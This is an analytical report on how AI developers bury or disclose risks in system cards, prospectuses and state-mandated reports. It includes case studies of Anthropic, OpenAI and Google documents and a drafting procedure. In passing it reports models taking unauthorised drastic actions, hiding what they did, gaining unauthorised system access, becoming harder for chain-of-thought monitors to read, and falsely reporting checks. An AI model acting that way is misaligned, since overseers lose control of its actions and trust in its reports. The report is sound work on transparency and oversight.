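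The scale applies only to material facts. The philosophers' concepts don't require materiality, since hiding news of a harmless earthquake still keeps someone in the dark, but there is no need to judge whether a fact was concealed if it makes no difference to any decision. Developers will usually dispute materiality first, by arguing that 7 failures in 50 runs are too few to matter. Some critics will instead want to count every fact that might matter.

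Disclosure is inadequate when findability is low. People who think that publication is enough will reject this criterion outright, and judges who expect investors to read from cover to cover may partly agree with them. The 50% threshold is arbitrary. For a fault that could kill people, a reviewer might reasonably want 80%, and should choose the figure before seeing the results. In the invented test, the footnote fails at both thresholds, and the version with the summary sentence passes only at 50%.

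The scale requires a misleading net impression for culpable obscuring, the third grade, but not for concealment. Developers know that hardly anyone reads their technical appendices, so without this condition every appendix with a material fact in it could earn them that grade. The condition limits the grade to cases where the developer led readers to expect something else. A summary can do this without an explicit claim such as "our safest model yet". If it reports several good results on honesty and leaves out the bad one, it is, in the words of the 1888 opinion, "in effect a representation that what is disclosed is the whole truth". A developer could avoid this by listing the omitted findings at the front.

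Concealment doesn't require a false impression, because hiding something on purpose is still hiding it, even if the other person never had a view about it. Mahon could accept this, since he objects only to calling it deception. Chisholm and Feehan would probably call it deception too. Readers who formed no false belief may still have lost the chance to take precautions, which is a reply to a company's objection that they have suffered no harm.

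People will argue most about intent and indifference. Anyone who judges by results will think it absurd that the same footnote can earn three different grades depending on motive. The scale considers motive because it grades responsibility, not damage, and a tired engineer's footnote can hurt more people than a deliberate one. Tort lawyers might object that indifference is too vague, or that "poor disclosure" is too lenient a grade for careless developers whom a court could hold liable for negligence. The grade is no defence to a lawsuit, and a reviewer who finds carelessness should report it.

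People within a company also know different things. Colton and Laskin had the shell company's lawyer and a former governor of Maryland handle the purchase, and told them almost nothing about the trust. The intermediaries could then deal with the agency in good faith, while the partners knew what they were hiding. Whoever writes a launch post may know just as little, so the reviewer should look at the most senior person who knew both the result and how the company was going to present it.

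The same scale works for omissions, which answers the worry that developers would get worse grades for publishing. A fact that appears nowhere has a findability of zero. Other conditions being equal, a developer that omits the fact can never get a better grade than one that puts it in a footnote, and it may get a worse one if a few more readers would have found the footnote. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* describes a case that belongs at the bottom of the scale. When Congress asked whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, the US director of national intelligence, James Clapper, answered "No sir." He wanted people to believe the opposite of the truth. A reviewer should call a denial like that a lie, and keep "concealment" for companies that hid the fact without denying it.

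A reviewer can usually prove the middle grades from the document, a test with readers and evidence of what the developer had been told. Purpose is harder to prove because it tends to depend on messages that outsiders never see, and if an accusation of concealment fails for lack of those messages, the developer can claim that it has been cleared. The middle grades are therefore useful, even though some critics will think they give companies an easy way out, since a developer accused of concealment would gladly settle for "poor disclosure". The reviewer can also send the developer the results of the findability test. If the footnote and the misleading summary are still there a month later, the developer can no longer claim ignorance, and the grade changes from poor disclosure to culpable obscuring.

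## Four AI documents put through the test

Real cases are harder to judge than an invented footnote. The four here are a system card from Anthropic, a system card and safety overview from OpenAI, a model card that Google published late, and Anthropic's IPO prospectus. In each case a reviewer has to pick a material fact, find where the company stated it, and see who noticed it and how soon. The verdicts are provisional because nobody appears to have published a findability test on any of these documents. They rely on press coverage instead, and journalists are better than most customers at finding bad news.

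### Claude Mythos Preview

While testing Claude Mythos Preview and using it internally, Anthropic found that the model occasionally took drastic, unauthorised steps to finish a difficult task. The selected partners were the readers who most needed to know this, because they would be letting the model work on their own software.

In its system card, Anthropic put the warning directly after the praise, where readers of the praise would soon reach it. The company first described the model's reliability and alignment as unprecedented, and explained that staff had come to give it more freedom and check on it less often. It then wrote that when the model did go wrong, it sometimes acted in ways the company found quite concerning, and that earlier versions had on rare occasions seemed to hide what they had done. By contrast, Roan Selection Trust printed its bankers' approval in bold at the front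 and left the limits of their work to Appendix Q.

The word "rare" is less helpful without a rate. If a partner runs the model 10,000 times a week, one drastic step in 10,000 runs would mean one a week, while one in a million would mean one about every two years.

The *Alignment Risk Update*, a separate document Anthropic published the same day, also covered the risk. Three days later Anthropic corrected a passage in it about red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard. The correction made clear that the testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A partner who read only the first version could have trusted the monitoring too much. But Anthropic made the correction quickly and listed it on the page after the cover, which suggests it was not trying to hide the weakness. Its 8 April corrections to the system card dealt with names, a misattributed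 quotation and an outside group's findings, not the unsanctioned actions.

Journalists wrote about the card within two days, though not always about its risks. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) took its headline from the 20 hours of psychiatry Anthropic had arranged for the model, but it also mentioned why the company was keeping the model from general release. Reviewers should check what the news coverage of a card was about before treating it as proof that the card's risks reached the public.

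In September Anthropic gave a clearer warning about a different change. On page 2 of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A customer can read both ratings and the reason in about 15 seconds.

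The Mythos Preview warning probably counts as adequate disclosure to the partners. That verdict relies on the layout of one passage, and this reliance is its weakest point. The alignment chapter is 91 pages long and the fullest discussion of the risk is in another document, so a partner's staff may have read neither and relied on what somebody told them.

### GPT-6 Astra

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. A developer can have a second program read this text and flag it if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that this monitoring was less effective than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that lets Astra act on its systems needs to know that, because it may be relying on OpenAI to notice trouble first.

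Point 5 of a numbered list in OpenAI's safety overview opens by stating plainly that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI repeated the list on its system card website, with the point in the same position. OpenAI was blunter in the text of the card, calling the decrease "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quoted a passage reporting lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths.

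The Stack reported this in a headline on the day the rollout began, and Gizmodo had published an article by the next day. By comparison, *Lazy Prices* found that investors took months to react to changes in annual reports. The press found the fact quickly partly because OpenAI had put it in a list of main points and many journalists were waiting for the card.

Customers who read only the announcements got a different picture. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presented the model as an advance in intelligence, reasoning and safety, and left the more consequential details to its safety disclosures. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had also promised in a blog post to release the model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI apparently did so, saying in point 4 of its list that it had added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools, which took significant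 computing power.

Monitoring can increase while monitorability gets worse, so a reader needs both facts to work out whether the share of harmful actions caught has risen or fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor used to catch 90 of every 100 harmful actions it checked and now catches 60. If OpenAI had previously checked half of its customers' traffic and now checks all of it, the share of harmful actions it catches would rise from 45% to 60%. If it had already been checking 80%, the share would fall from 72% to 60%. The phrase "additional monitoring" on its own could therefore be a half-truth, accurate but misleading to a customer. The missing qualification appears in another document, covered in point 5.

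In point 3, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show. In point 4, it called alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and described monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Gizmodo reported that in one test, simply telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. So the main protection is hard to verify and the backup has become weaker. OpenAI disclosed both weaknesses, but readers have to combine three consecutive points to make this second connection.

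American judges would probably not call that piecemeal disclosure. The shareholders in *Vento* had to find two figures in different filings and multiply them, whereas here the pieces are next to each other in one list. But the hospital manager from the earlier examples might still miss the connection, because she would be unlikely to search for a specialist's word like "monitorability". OpenAI could have written that it is now harder to tell from the model's reasoning what the model is about to do.

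There is little evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the decrease. Point 5 opens more mildly than the text of the card, but a company that wanted to hide the decrease would not have listed it among its main points or stated it so directly. The disclosure was adequate for regulators, specialists and anyone who follows the technology press, but probably poor for customers who saw only the launch announcement. The judgment about customers is less certain, because many of them may have heard the news elsewhere. A reviewer would have to ask them what they thought "additional monitoring" meant. If most thought it meant that OpenAI could now see more of what the model was doing, and OpenAI knew this, the grade would drop to culpable obscuring.

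### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. The 17-page card that the Future of Life Institute counted was for a later preview version.

During those three weeks, nobody could find any fact in the card, so measures of depth or reading time do not apply. The simplest measure of a delay is the share of users who started before the card came out. If the same number of people began using a model every week, a three-week delay would mean that a quarter of those who started in the first 12 weeks had no card to consult when they started. New users tend to arrive fastest at launch, so the true share would probably be higher.

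Google could argue that an experimental release is a kind of test, and that a company should write its report after testing ends. That argument would be good if only a few testers had access, but it is weaker for a model the public can use, because the "experimental" label doesn't make a harmful answer less harmful. In July 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public releases. That promise matters because, in Carson's view, withholding information can become deception when someone has promised to provide it, although a promise to publish a report is not a promise to publish it by a particular date.

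The delay alone doesn't show why a model card is late. Staff may have been busy with the launch, or the company may know about a bad result and prefer to announce it after the reviews have been written. Evidence for the second explanation would have to come from outside the card, such as the date the tests finished. If Google had the results before the launch and could have published them in a day, the delay would be difficult to excuse. If the tests ended in April, the better criticism would be that Google released the model before it had finished testing it.

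The Gemini 2.5 Pro card therefore rates as poor disclosure for the first three weeks, with no finding of burying. This verdict is weakest on materiality, because the scale applies only to material facts, and a delay harms only readers who would have acted on something in the card. A critic who can't name such a fact can complain that Google broke a commitment, but shouldn't allege that it hid a danger.

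Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, needs the same check on dates. Google announced it at the end of September 2026 with restricted access, and about a month later Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that it was still in its evaluation period. In a gradual release, the first testers need the relevant findings when they get access, which Google could share privately, and the public needs a report by the time it can use the model. A reviewer should therefore compare the date each group got access with the date it received the information, and should not call the report late merely because it came out after the announcement.

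### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Much of the attention went to one risk factor, a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The notice that Anthropic (2026) posted on the day of the filing gave the proposed stock symbol and the banks' addresses but no risks. Securities rules limit what a company may put in such a notice, so a reviewer shouldn't count this against the company. The prospectus cover matters more. On the cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic describes its commitment to AI safety and explains its voting structure at length, then refers readers to page 30 for the risk factors without naming any of them. Inside the October filing, the founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that anything as powerful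 as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", but the detail was in the risk factors.

There was a great deal of it. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, published word counts as well:

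| Company | Words of risk factors | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Meta | 15,600 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, who says companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Anthropic also has more unusual risks to explain than most companies. But few small investors will spend nearly five hours reading all 93 pages. SEC rules require a summary of at most two pages when the risk factors run to more than 15, and a reviewer should give that summary more weight than the full section.

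### Candid or downplayed

Mills called the filing "unusually candid" and thought its risk factors were the wildest in the history of public offerings. Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

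Mowshowitz, who reviewed the S-1 at length as he does system cards, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. He thought the company wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

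Mills compared Anthropic with other companies going public, none of which had warned investors about human extinction, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with how dangerous he believes the technology to be. A prospectus can be more alarming than any before it and still be milder than what its writers believe.

His remark about grammar raises the question of who is responsible. The filing is fairly specific about past events, since Anthropic wrote about its own models and said what one of them had done with a password it found. Describing those incidents as something that "could" happen would have repeated Facebook's mistake with Cambridge Analytica. The gravest warning is more general. In the wording CBS and Mint quote, advanced AI could pose existential risks, and AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", which an investor could read as a warning about the whole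 industry.

The warning also leaves readers to guess how likely the catastrophe is. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that one of his colleagues put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10%, and it already raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle the subject. "Could pose" fits a 10% chance as well as a one-in-a-million chance. Under the balancing test in *Basic*, that difference would normally matter a great deal.

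Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reasons to leave such a figure out. It is one employee's opinion, no accepted method exists for checking it, and investors might mistake a number in a prospectus for a measurement. Mint also notes that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet within a year, or even within six months. Because he said this publicly, the mild wording in the prospectus is weaker evidence of intent to conceal than it would be if Anthropic had shared such fears only with its board.

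### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Most risk factors end with what would happen to the company, and Anthropic's do too. Anthropic warned, for example, that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. This could lead to safety incidents, new regulation or reputational harm, and "could adversely affect our business". A reader who isn't a shareholder learns that people might get hurt, but not who, how badly or what they could do about it.

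Critics could fairly complain that harm to others appears in the prospectus mainly as a cause of harm to Anthropic. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the conflict between capability and safety was a governance issue with possible consequences for society, and "not an ordinary technology risk". But a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares, and the company can reply that the public should look in its system cards and risk reports. That reply is acceptable as long as those documents contain the missing information.

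Extinction is a strange risk to disclose to an investor. Mowshowitz joked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. The end of humanity would wipe out every other investment too, so the risk gives an investor little reason to prefer one company to another. On strictly financial grounds, Anthropic might have left extinction out, though few lawyers would have advised it. Smaller disasters are different because they could ruin Anthropic without ruining its competitors.

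Ordinary shareholders also can't do much with the warning after they buy. The prospectus cover describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors who think Anthropic is taking too many risks can sell, but they can't outvote the founders on those matters.

### What changed before the shares went on sale

A company can amend its registration statement several times before it sells any shares. Anthropic's most important change on safety concerned a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company reaches that threshold when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

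| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic disclosed about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It didn't consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

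The first of these passages was new to the risk factors, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), published on the evening of the filing, US time. The article's listed reading time is 51 minutes, which may be too long for some busy readers. TechCrunch also covered the change. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article that relays TechCrunch's report, adds that Anthropic admitted it hadn't always recognised such accelerations at once and might miss one in future.

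The documents of 9 and 10 November are harder to assess. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot as co-author, points out that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. But an investor who read the amendment learned that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, while a customer or regulator who read about that threshold in the system card learned that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Unless Anthropic told readers of the card that it was about to make a company-wide determination, their impression would have been out of date within a day.

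Anthropic could have prevented this with one sentence in the card. It may have been an accident, because safety staff and securities lawyers were probably working on different documents with different deadlines.

The first S-1 also left Anthropic's third-quarter revenue blank on 26 October, and some people claimed that the company was hiding poor results. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought 26 days was too short a time to prepare figures to the standard of an S-1, and readers could work out the results in various ways. But Kaiser-Frazer's investors could also have worked out its December profit by subtraction, and Judge Hand thought that inadequate. Unlike Kaiser-Frazer, Anthropic filled in the blanks before it sold any shares. On 2 November it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

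The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* also doubted that the company was deliberately withholding disappointing results. If Anthropic had wanted to delay them, it could have presented figures up to June without leaving blanks for September. Its June accounts would in any case have become too old to use on 13 November. The article was more puzzled by a table of contractual obligations that was blank in the first confidential draft, in five amendments to it and in the October filing. In the November amendment, Anthropic disclosed about $320 billion of obligations and, separately, a wider total of $895.4 billion that includes deals signed after the end of September. Neither figure includes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, because those agreements had no fixed amounts.

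Those excluded payments fit the description of a buried fact better than the extinction warning does. They would add between 17% and 20% to the wider total, and a reader who stops at the table won't know about them. But there is a reasonable accounting explanation for leaving them out, and anyone complaining would need to show that the company didn't disclose the exclusion close to the table.

### What the offering's success proves

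Investors weren't put off. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. It priced them at $83, and they closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above that price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

The day before trading began, about 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that they were worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. The threshold passages that Anthropic added on 2 and 10 November dealt with the same subject, so the concern was public when people bought shares.

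A rising share price doesn't show that buyers had read the risk factors, though. Some may have read them and decided that the growth was worth the danger, or assumed that owning the shares wouldn't make a catastrophe any worse for them. Others may have bought because everyone was talking about the company. Investors who bought in the offering generally can't recover damages under section 11 while the shares trade above the offering price, because they haven't lost anything. Courts are therefore unlikely to examine the layout of this prospectus unless the shares fall.

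Anthropic's prospectus deserves a provisional grade of adequate disclosure to investors for its warning about catastrophic risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and several other journalists reported the warning on the day of the filing, more than three weeks before anyone could buy shares on the Nasdaq. The weakest point in the case for this grade is whether investors understood how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, since the warning is worded generally. The grade covers only investors. The Mythos 5.2 card may have poorly disclosed the news about the threshold to customers who relied on it, but a reviewer would need to read the card's whole discussion of the threshold before reaching a firmer conclusion.

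OpenAI may soon provide a direct comparison, since The National reports that it is widely expected to go public in 2027. Its lawyers would then have to decide whether to list the decrease in Astra's monitorability as a risk factor. An investor might not think it important unless it led to an expensive accident. Leaving it out of the prospectus would probably be defensible, since OpenAI has already disclosed it in the document meant for the model's users.

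## Rules and drafting practices that keep risks visible

The developers in these four cases largely decided where each risk would appear. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have begun to regulate such reports, and securities and patent officials have tried for longer to keep important facts from being buried in long documents. One test of each rule is whether a company could obey it and still bury a risk. A company could do so under all three state laws, because they mostly govern whether a document is available and do little to ensure that readers notice what is in it.

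### What the state AI laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time it releases such a model, a developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a transparency report". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include in the report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

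In SB 53, "clearly and conspicuously" describes how a developer publishes the report, whereas the FTC's staff would ask whether readers received the information. A later paragraph makes a broader reading of SB 53 hard to defend, because a developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" is "deemed in compliance". A developer could therefore summarise its biological weapons results on page 171 of a 240-page card, link to the card from its home page, and satisfy the reporting requirement. A state lawyer might argue that a passage nobody can find is not a summary, but the act sets no length, position or style for one. The paragraph is probably meant to save developers from publishing the same facts twice, which is sensible.

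New York's law has the same paragraph. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the paragraph and adds some requirements of its own.

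| Provision | Operative words | States | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the report | "clearly and conspicuously publish" | All three | Availability of the document |
| Larger documents | "deemed in compliance" | All three | Availability, with no limit on where the fact goes |
| Misleading statements | "materially false or misleading statement" | All three | The impression a statement gives, mainly about catastrophic risk |
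| Format of summaries | "machine-readable format" | Illinois | Whether software can extract the fact |
| Audit results | "high-level summary of the audit findings" | Illinois | Availability of an outsider's conclusions |
| Future rules | "additional reporting or publication requirements" | New York | Either, depending on what officials write |

The laws are stricter about timing. A developer must publish before or when it makes the model available to outsiders. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google's three-week delay would have been hard to defend under this rule. Google might have argued that the release was experimental, since the laws exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but that would be a strange description of a release to the general public.

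### When a buried fact could still break the law

The ban on misleading statements is more useful to a critic of a buried fact. It should also cover a launch post, since it isn't limited to the transparency report. If a developer announced that its tests had found no serious biological risk, and a footnote in the card reported the opposite, a state attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even though the footnote was accurate. But the ban applies to statements, so a developer that buried the result without offering reassurance about it would probably be safe, much as a company that stays silent is safe under Rule 10b-5(b) after *Macquarie*.

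All three states exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer relying on this exemption has to have been both sincere and reasonable, whereas investors suing under Rule 10b-5 have to prove intent or recklessness. An executive who honestly believed a reassuring summary could still fall outside the exemption if the developer's own reader test had shown that almost nobody found the footnote that contradicted it.

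The laws' definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

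The accident at the invented chemical plant would kill 100 people, twice the threshold, but a fault in the controls is none of those things. The update model's false reports would probably fall outside the definition too, although a lawyer might argue that a model that lies to its operator is evading control. So a developer could leave either finding out of the required summaries, and a misleading sentence about it might not violate the ban, even though both findings could matter a great deal to a plant manager or a hospital.

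Enforcement is also up to officials. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek penalties. A customer who was misled would have to rely on other laws.

The legislators wrote rules about visibility in two places, one of which covers redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a published report, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing. But the developer has no duty to point out a fact that it leaves on page 171.

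The other concerns serious incidents, which developers must report to the state. The reporting form has to include "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident", which a hospital manager would also want in a system card. But all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so the plain statements go to officials who deal with AI full time, and everybody else has to rely on the card. The public will get only anonymised, combined information about incidents, in annual reports that start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

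### Machine-readable summaries and audits in Illinois

Illinois goes further than the other two states, which could make burying risks harder. It requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This applies even to summaries deep inside a system card, because the paragraph on larger documents exempts developers only from the paragraphs that list what to publish, and the format rule is in a separate one.

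A newspaper or a consumer group could then extract the summaries from every card and compare them. That would help because, as Mamirov and colleagues found, the same information appears under dozens of different headings. But the act doesn't define "machine-readable", so a developer might claim that ordinary text on a web page qualifies. A machine-readable summary can also still be vague.

Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act.

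An auditor who found the key summary on page 171 would have trouble objecting, because auditors report on compliance and the act allows that placement. The auditor could still report a misleading statement, because the audit also covers the ban on such statements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary of the findings. The lead auditor signs the report but does not have to approve the developer's summary of it.

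Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, signatories whose models pose systemic risks send a full report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. This could produce shorter public documents, which the regulator could compare with the full text. But members of the public who suspected that a summary left out something important could not check it against the full report.

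### Rules on length and order in other fields

Since 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to write the cover, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English, which means short sentences, everyday words, the active voice and no legal jargon. In 2020 it began requiring a summary of the risk factors, at most two pages long, when they run past 15 pages. It also told companies to put generic risks, the kind that apply to almost any business, at the end under their own heading.

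The 2020 changes regulate the order of risk factors but don't limit their total length. Anthropic could publish 93 pages of them, but it also had to provide a summary of at most two pages. At about 750 words a page, that is 1,500 words, which takes about six minutes to read instead of nearly five hours. A company with 100 risks to summarise would have 15 words for each, hardly more than a heading. The limit therefore forces a company to choose its main risks, and the rule largely lets it decide which those are.

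Evidence that these rules help readers is mostly indirect. Annual reports grew longer and more generic over the period that Dyer and colleagues studied, so the plain-English campaign evidently didn't make them shorter or more specific, though it may have improved individual sentences. Separating serious risks from minor ones, as the SEC does by moving generic risks to the back, has better support. Bold red type worked in the Xylopinol experiment, though only on a six-item list.

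Since January 2025, the US patent office has charged applicants $200 for submitting more than 50 references, a total of $500 for more than 100, and a total of $800 for more than 200. The 94 references that Molins sent would have cost $200, which is too little to deter anyone protecting a valuable patent. The fee might not have applied to Cantor's 1,139 pages of exhibits, because it depends on the number of references, not their length.

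The fee may discourage careless applicants from sending everything in their files, and it helps pay for the examiner's time. But honest and deceptive applicants pay the same fee, and neither has to mark the reference that matters. A per-page charge for system cards would have the same faults.

### A drafting procedure

A developer can make its risks visible without waiting for a better law. It needs about five steps and one editor with authority over the whole card, who can overrule the team that wrote a chapter.

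The editor begins by ranking the findings by severity for the least expert group that has to act on them. Frequency is a poor guide. Suppose the update model declines 10 of 50 routine updates, falsely reports a check in 7 of 50 long runs, and installs updates in the wrong order in 2 of 50. A hospital that runs 200 updates a month would see the following if the rates in the tests held:

| Finding | Times a month | What happens | Would the manager notice? | Where it belongs |
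|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a routine update | 40 | A person has to approve it | At once | Chapter |
| Falsely reports a check | 28 | A faulty update may go live | Perhaps only when something breaks | Summary and launch post |
| Installs updates in the wrong order | 8 | The hospital's software reverses it | In the log | Chapter, with a line in the summary |

If 2% of updates have a fault that the missing check would have caught, the 28 false reports let through about seven faulty updates a year, compared with about one under the previous model. The most frequent problem is the least serious because people notice it straight away and lose only a few minutes. The editor should write down the reasons for the ranking, since colleagues will argue with it and a reviewer may want to know how the developer made it.

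The top findings then go into the summary and the launch post, in the same words. The editor could reserve the first page of the summary for results that might change a reader's decision and give benchmark scores whatever space remains. If the marketing team objects to a sentence in the launch post, it has to persuade the editor before cutting it. This also prevents someone who hasn't read the technical chapters from mistakenly writing "our safest model yet".

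Next, the editor links each finding to its evidence with a label that states the finding. The evidence page should link back to the summary, so that a specialist who reads the evidence first can see how the developer described the result to everyone else and quickly object if the description seems too mild.

The fourth step is a list of changes since the last report. Each line gives the old result, the new one and the page. The list should include results that got better, tests the developer has dropped, and any reassurance it has withdrawn. In *Lazy Prices*, investors had to compare whole reports to find such changes. The state laws already require a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a developer that quietly drops a test from its system card has no equivalent duty.

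Before release, the developer should run a findability test on the draft with people from the intended audience, and decide in advance what share of them must locate the most important findings. If the draft fails, the editor should rewrite the summary and test it on new readers, because the first group already knows the answer. Readers can work simultaneously, so the test takes an afternoon once the developer has recruited them, which addresses the usual objection about time pressure. The developer should keep the drafts and the results. If somebody later complains, these records are good evidence of honest intent, unless the developer ignored the results, in which case they would count against it.

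Readers also benefit when different developers use the same headings. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can copy and run) on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. They say developers often bury safety information in general-purpose description files, and they propose a standard safety card that would cover which earlier models a model was built from, how its makers trained it to behave, and how it performed in realistic safety tests.

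That complaint is a judgement about layout, since Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords and didn't test readers. They did find that popular models were no better documented than others, which suggests that customers aren't pushing developers towards clearer reports. A common template would save readers some searching, but it wouldn't replace the ranking, because the worst finding about a model may not fit any standard field.

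### One finding before and after

An unedited summary of the false reports might look like this:

> The model performed strongly in our honesty evaluations, improving on its predecessor in 9 of 11 categories. Like all current models, it may occasionally make inaccurate statements about its own actions. We take this seriously and are continuing to investigate.

Every sentence could be true. After editing, it would read:

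> The model sometimes reports running a check that it did not run. It did this in 7 of 50 long test runs, compared with 1 of 50 for the previous model. If you let it install updates unattended, we recommend using a separate tool to confirm each check. We have not found the cause. Page 171 describes the test, and page 230 has the logs.

The second version is 26 words longer, or about seven seconds of reading. The first version opens with the good average and then presents the failure as a possibility common to every model. A manager reading it would have no reason to think the problem had got worse or that she could do anything about it. The second version gives her a rate, a comparison and a precaution, and states what the developer doesn't know.

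The good results on honesty can follow in the next paragraph. The launch post needs only the first two sentences and a link to page 171. If the fault could help an attacker, the developer could drop the page references and say that it has given the details to a regulator. The manager would still know what precaution to take.

### How a good summary goes wrong

A developer that knows people read only the summary has more reason to slant it. An accurate but selective summary can be worse than none, because readers assume it covers what matters. In *Semiconductor Energy*, the applicant misled the examiner this way with a partial translation. A company could follow the whole procedure above and still rank its findings in a self-serving order.

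The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the editor sign the summary. The staff who ran the tests could confirm that it includes the result they consider most worrying, or record their disagreement in the card. An outside laboratory could write a paragraph that the developer may not edit. In Illinois, developers could ask the auditor to approve the summary of the audit, although the act doesn't require it. None of these people is entirely independent, since staff want to keep their jobs and laboratories want future access to models. Still, a developer would find it harder to mislead readers if several people had to agree.

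Standard phrases are a subtler problem because both the companies that repeat them and their readers stop thinking about the words. Readers can't do much with a general warning that a model may produce harmful content, but Chae and colleagues found that developers of open-weight models often rely on such disclaimers without reporting how they tested the model, which failures they saw or what conditions made it less safe.

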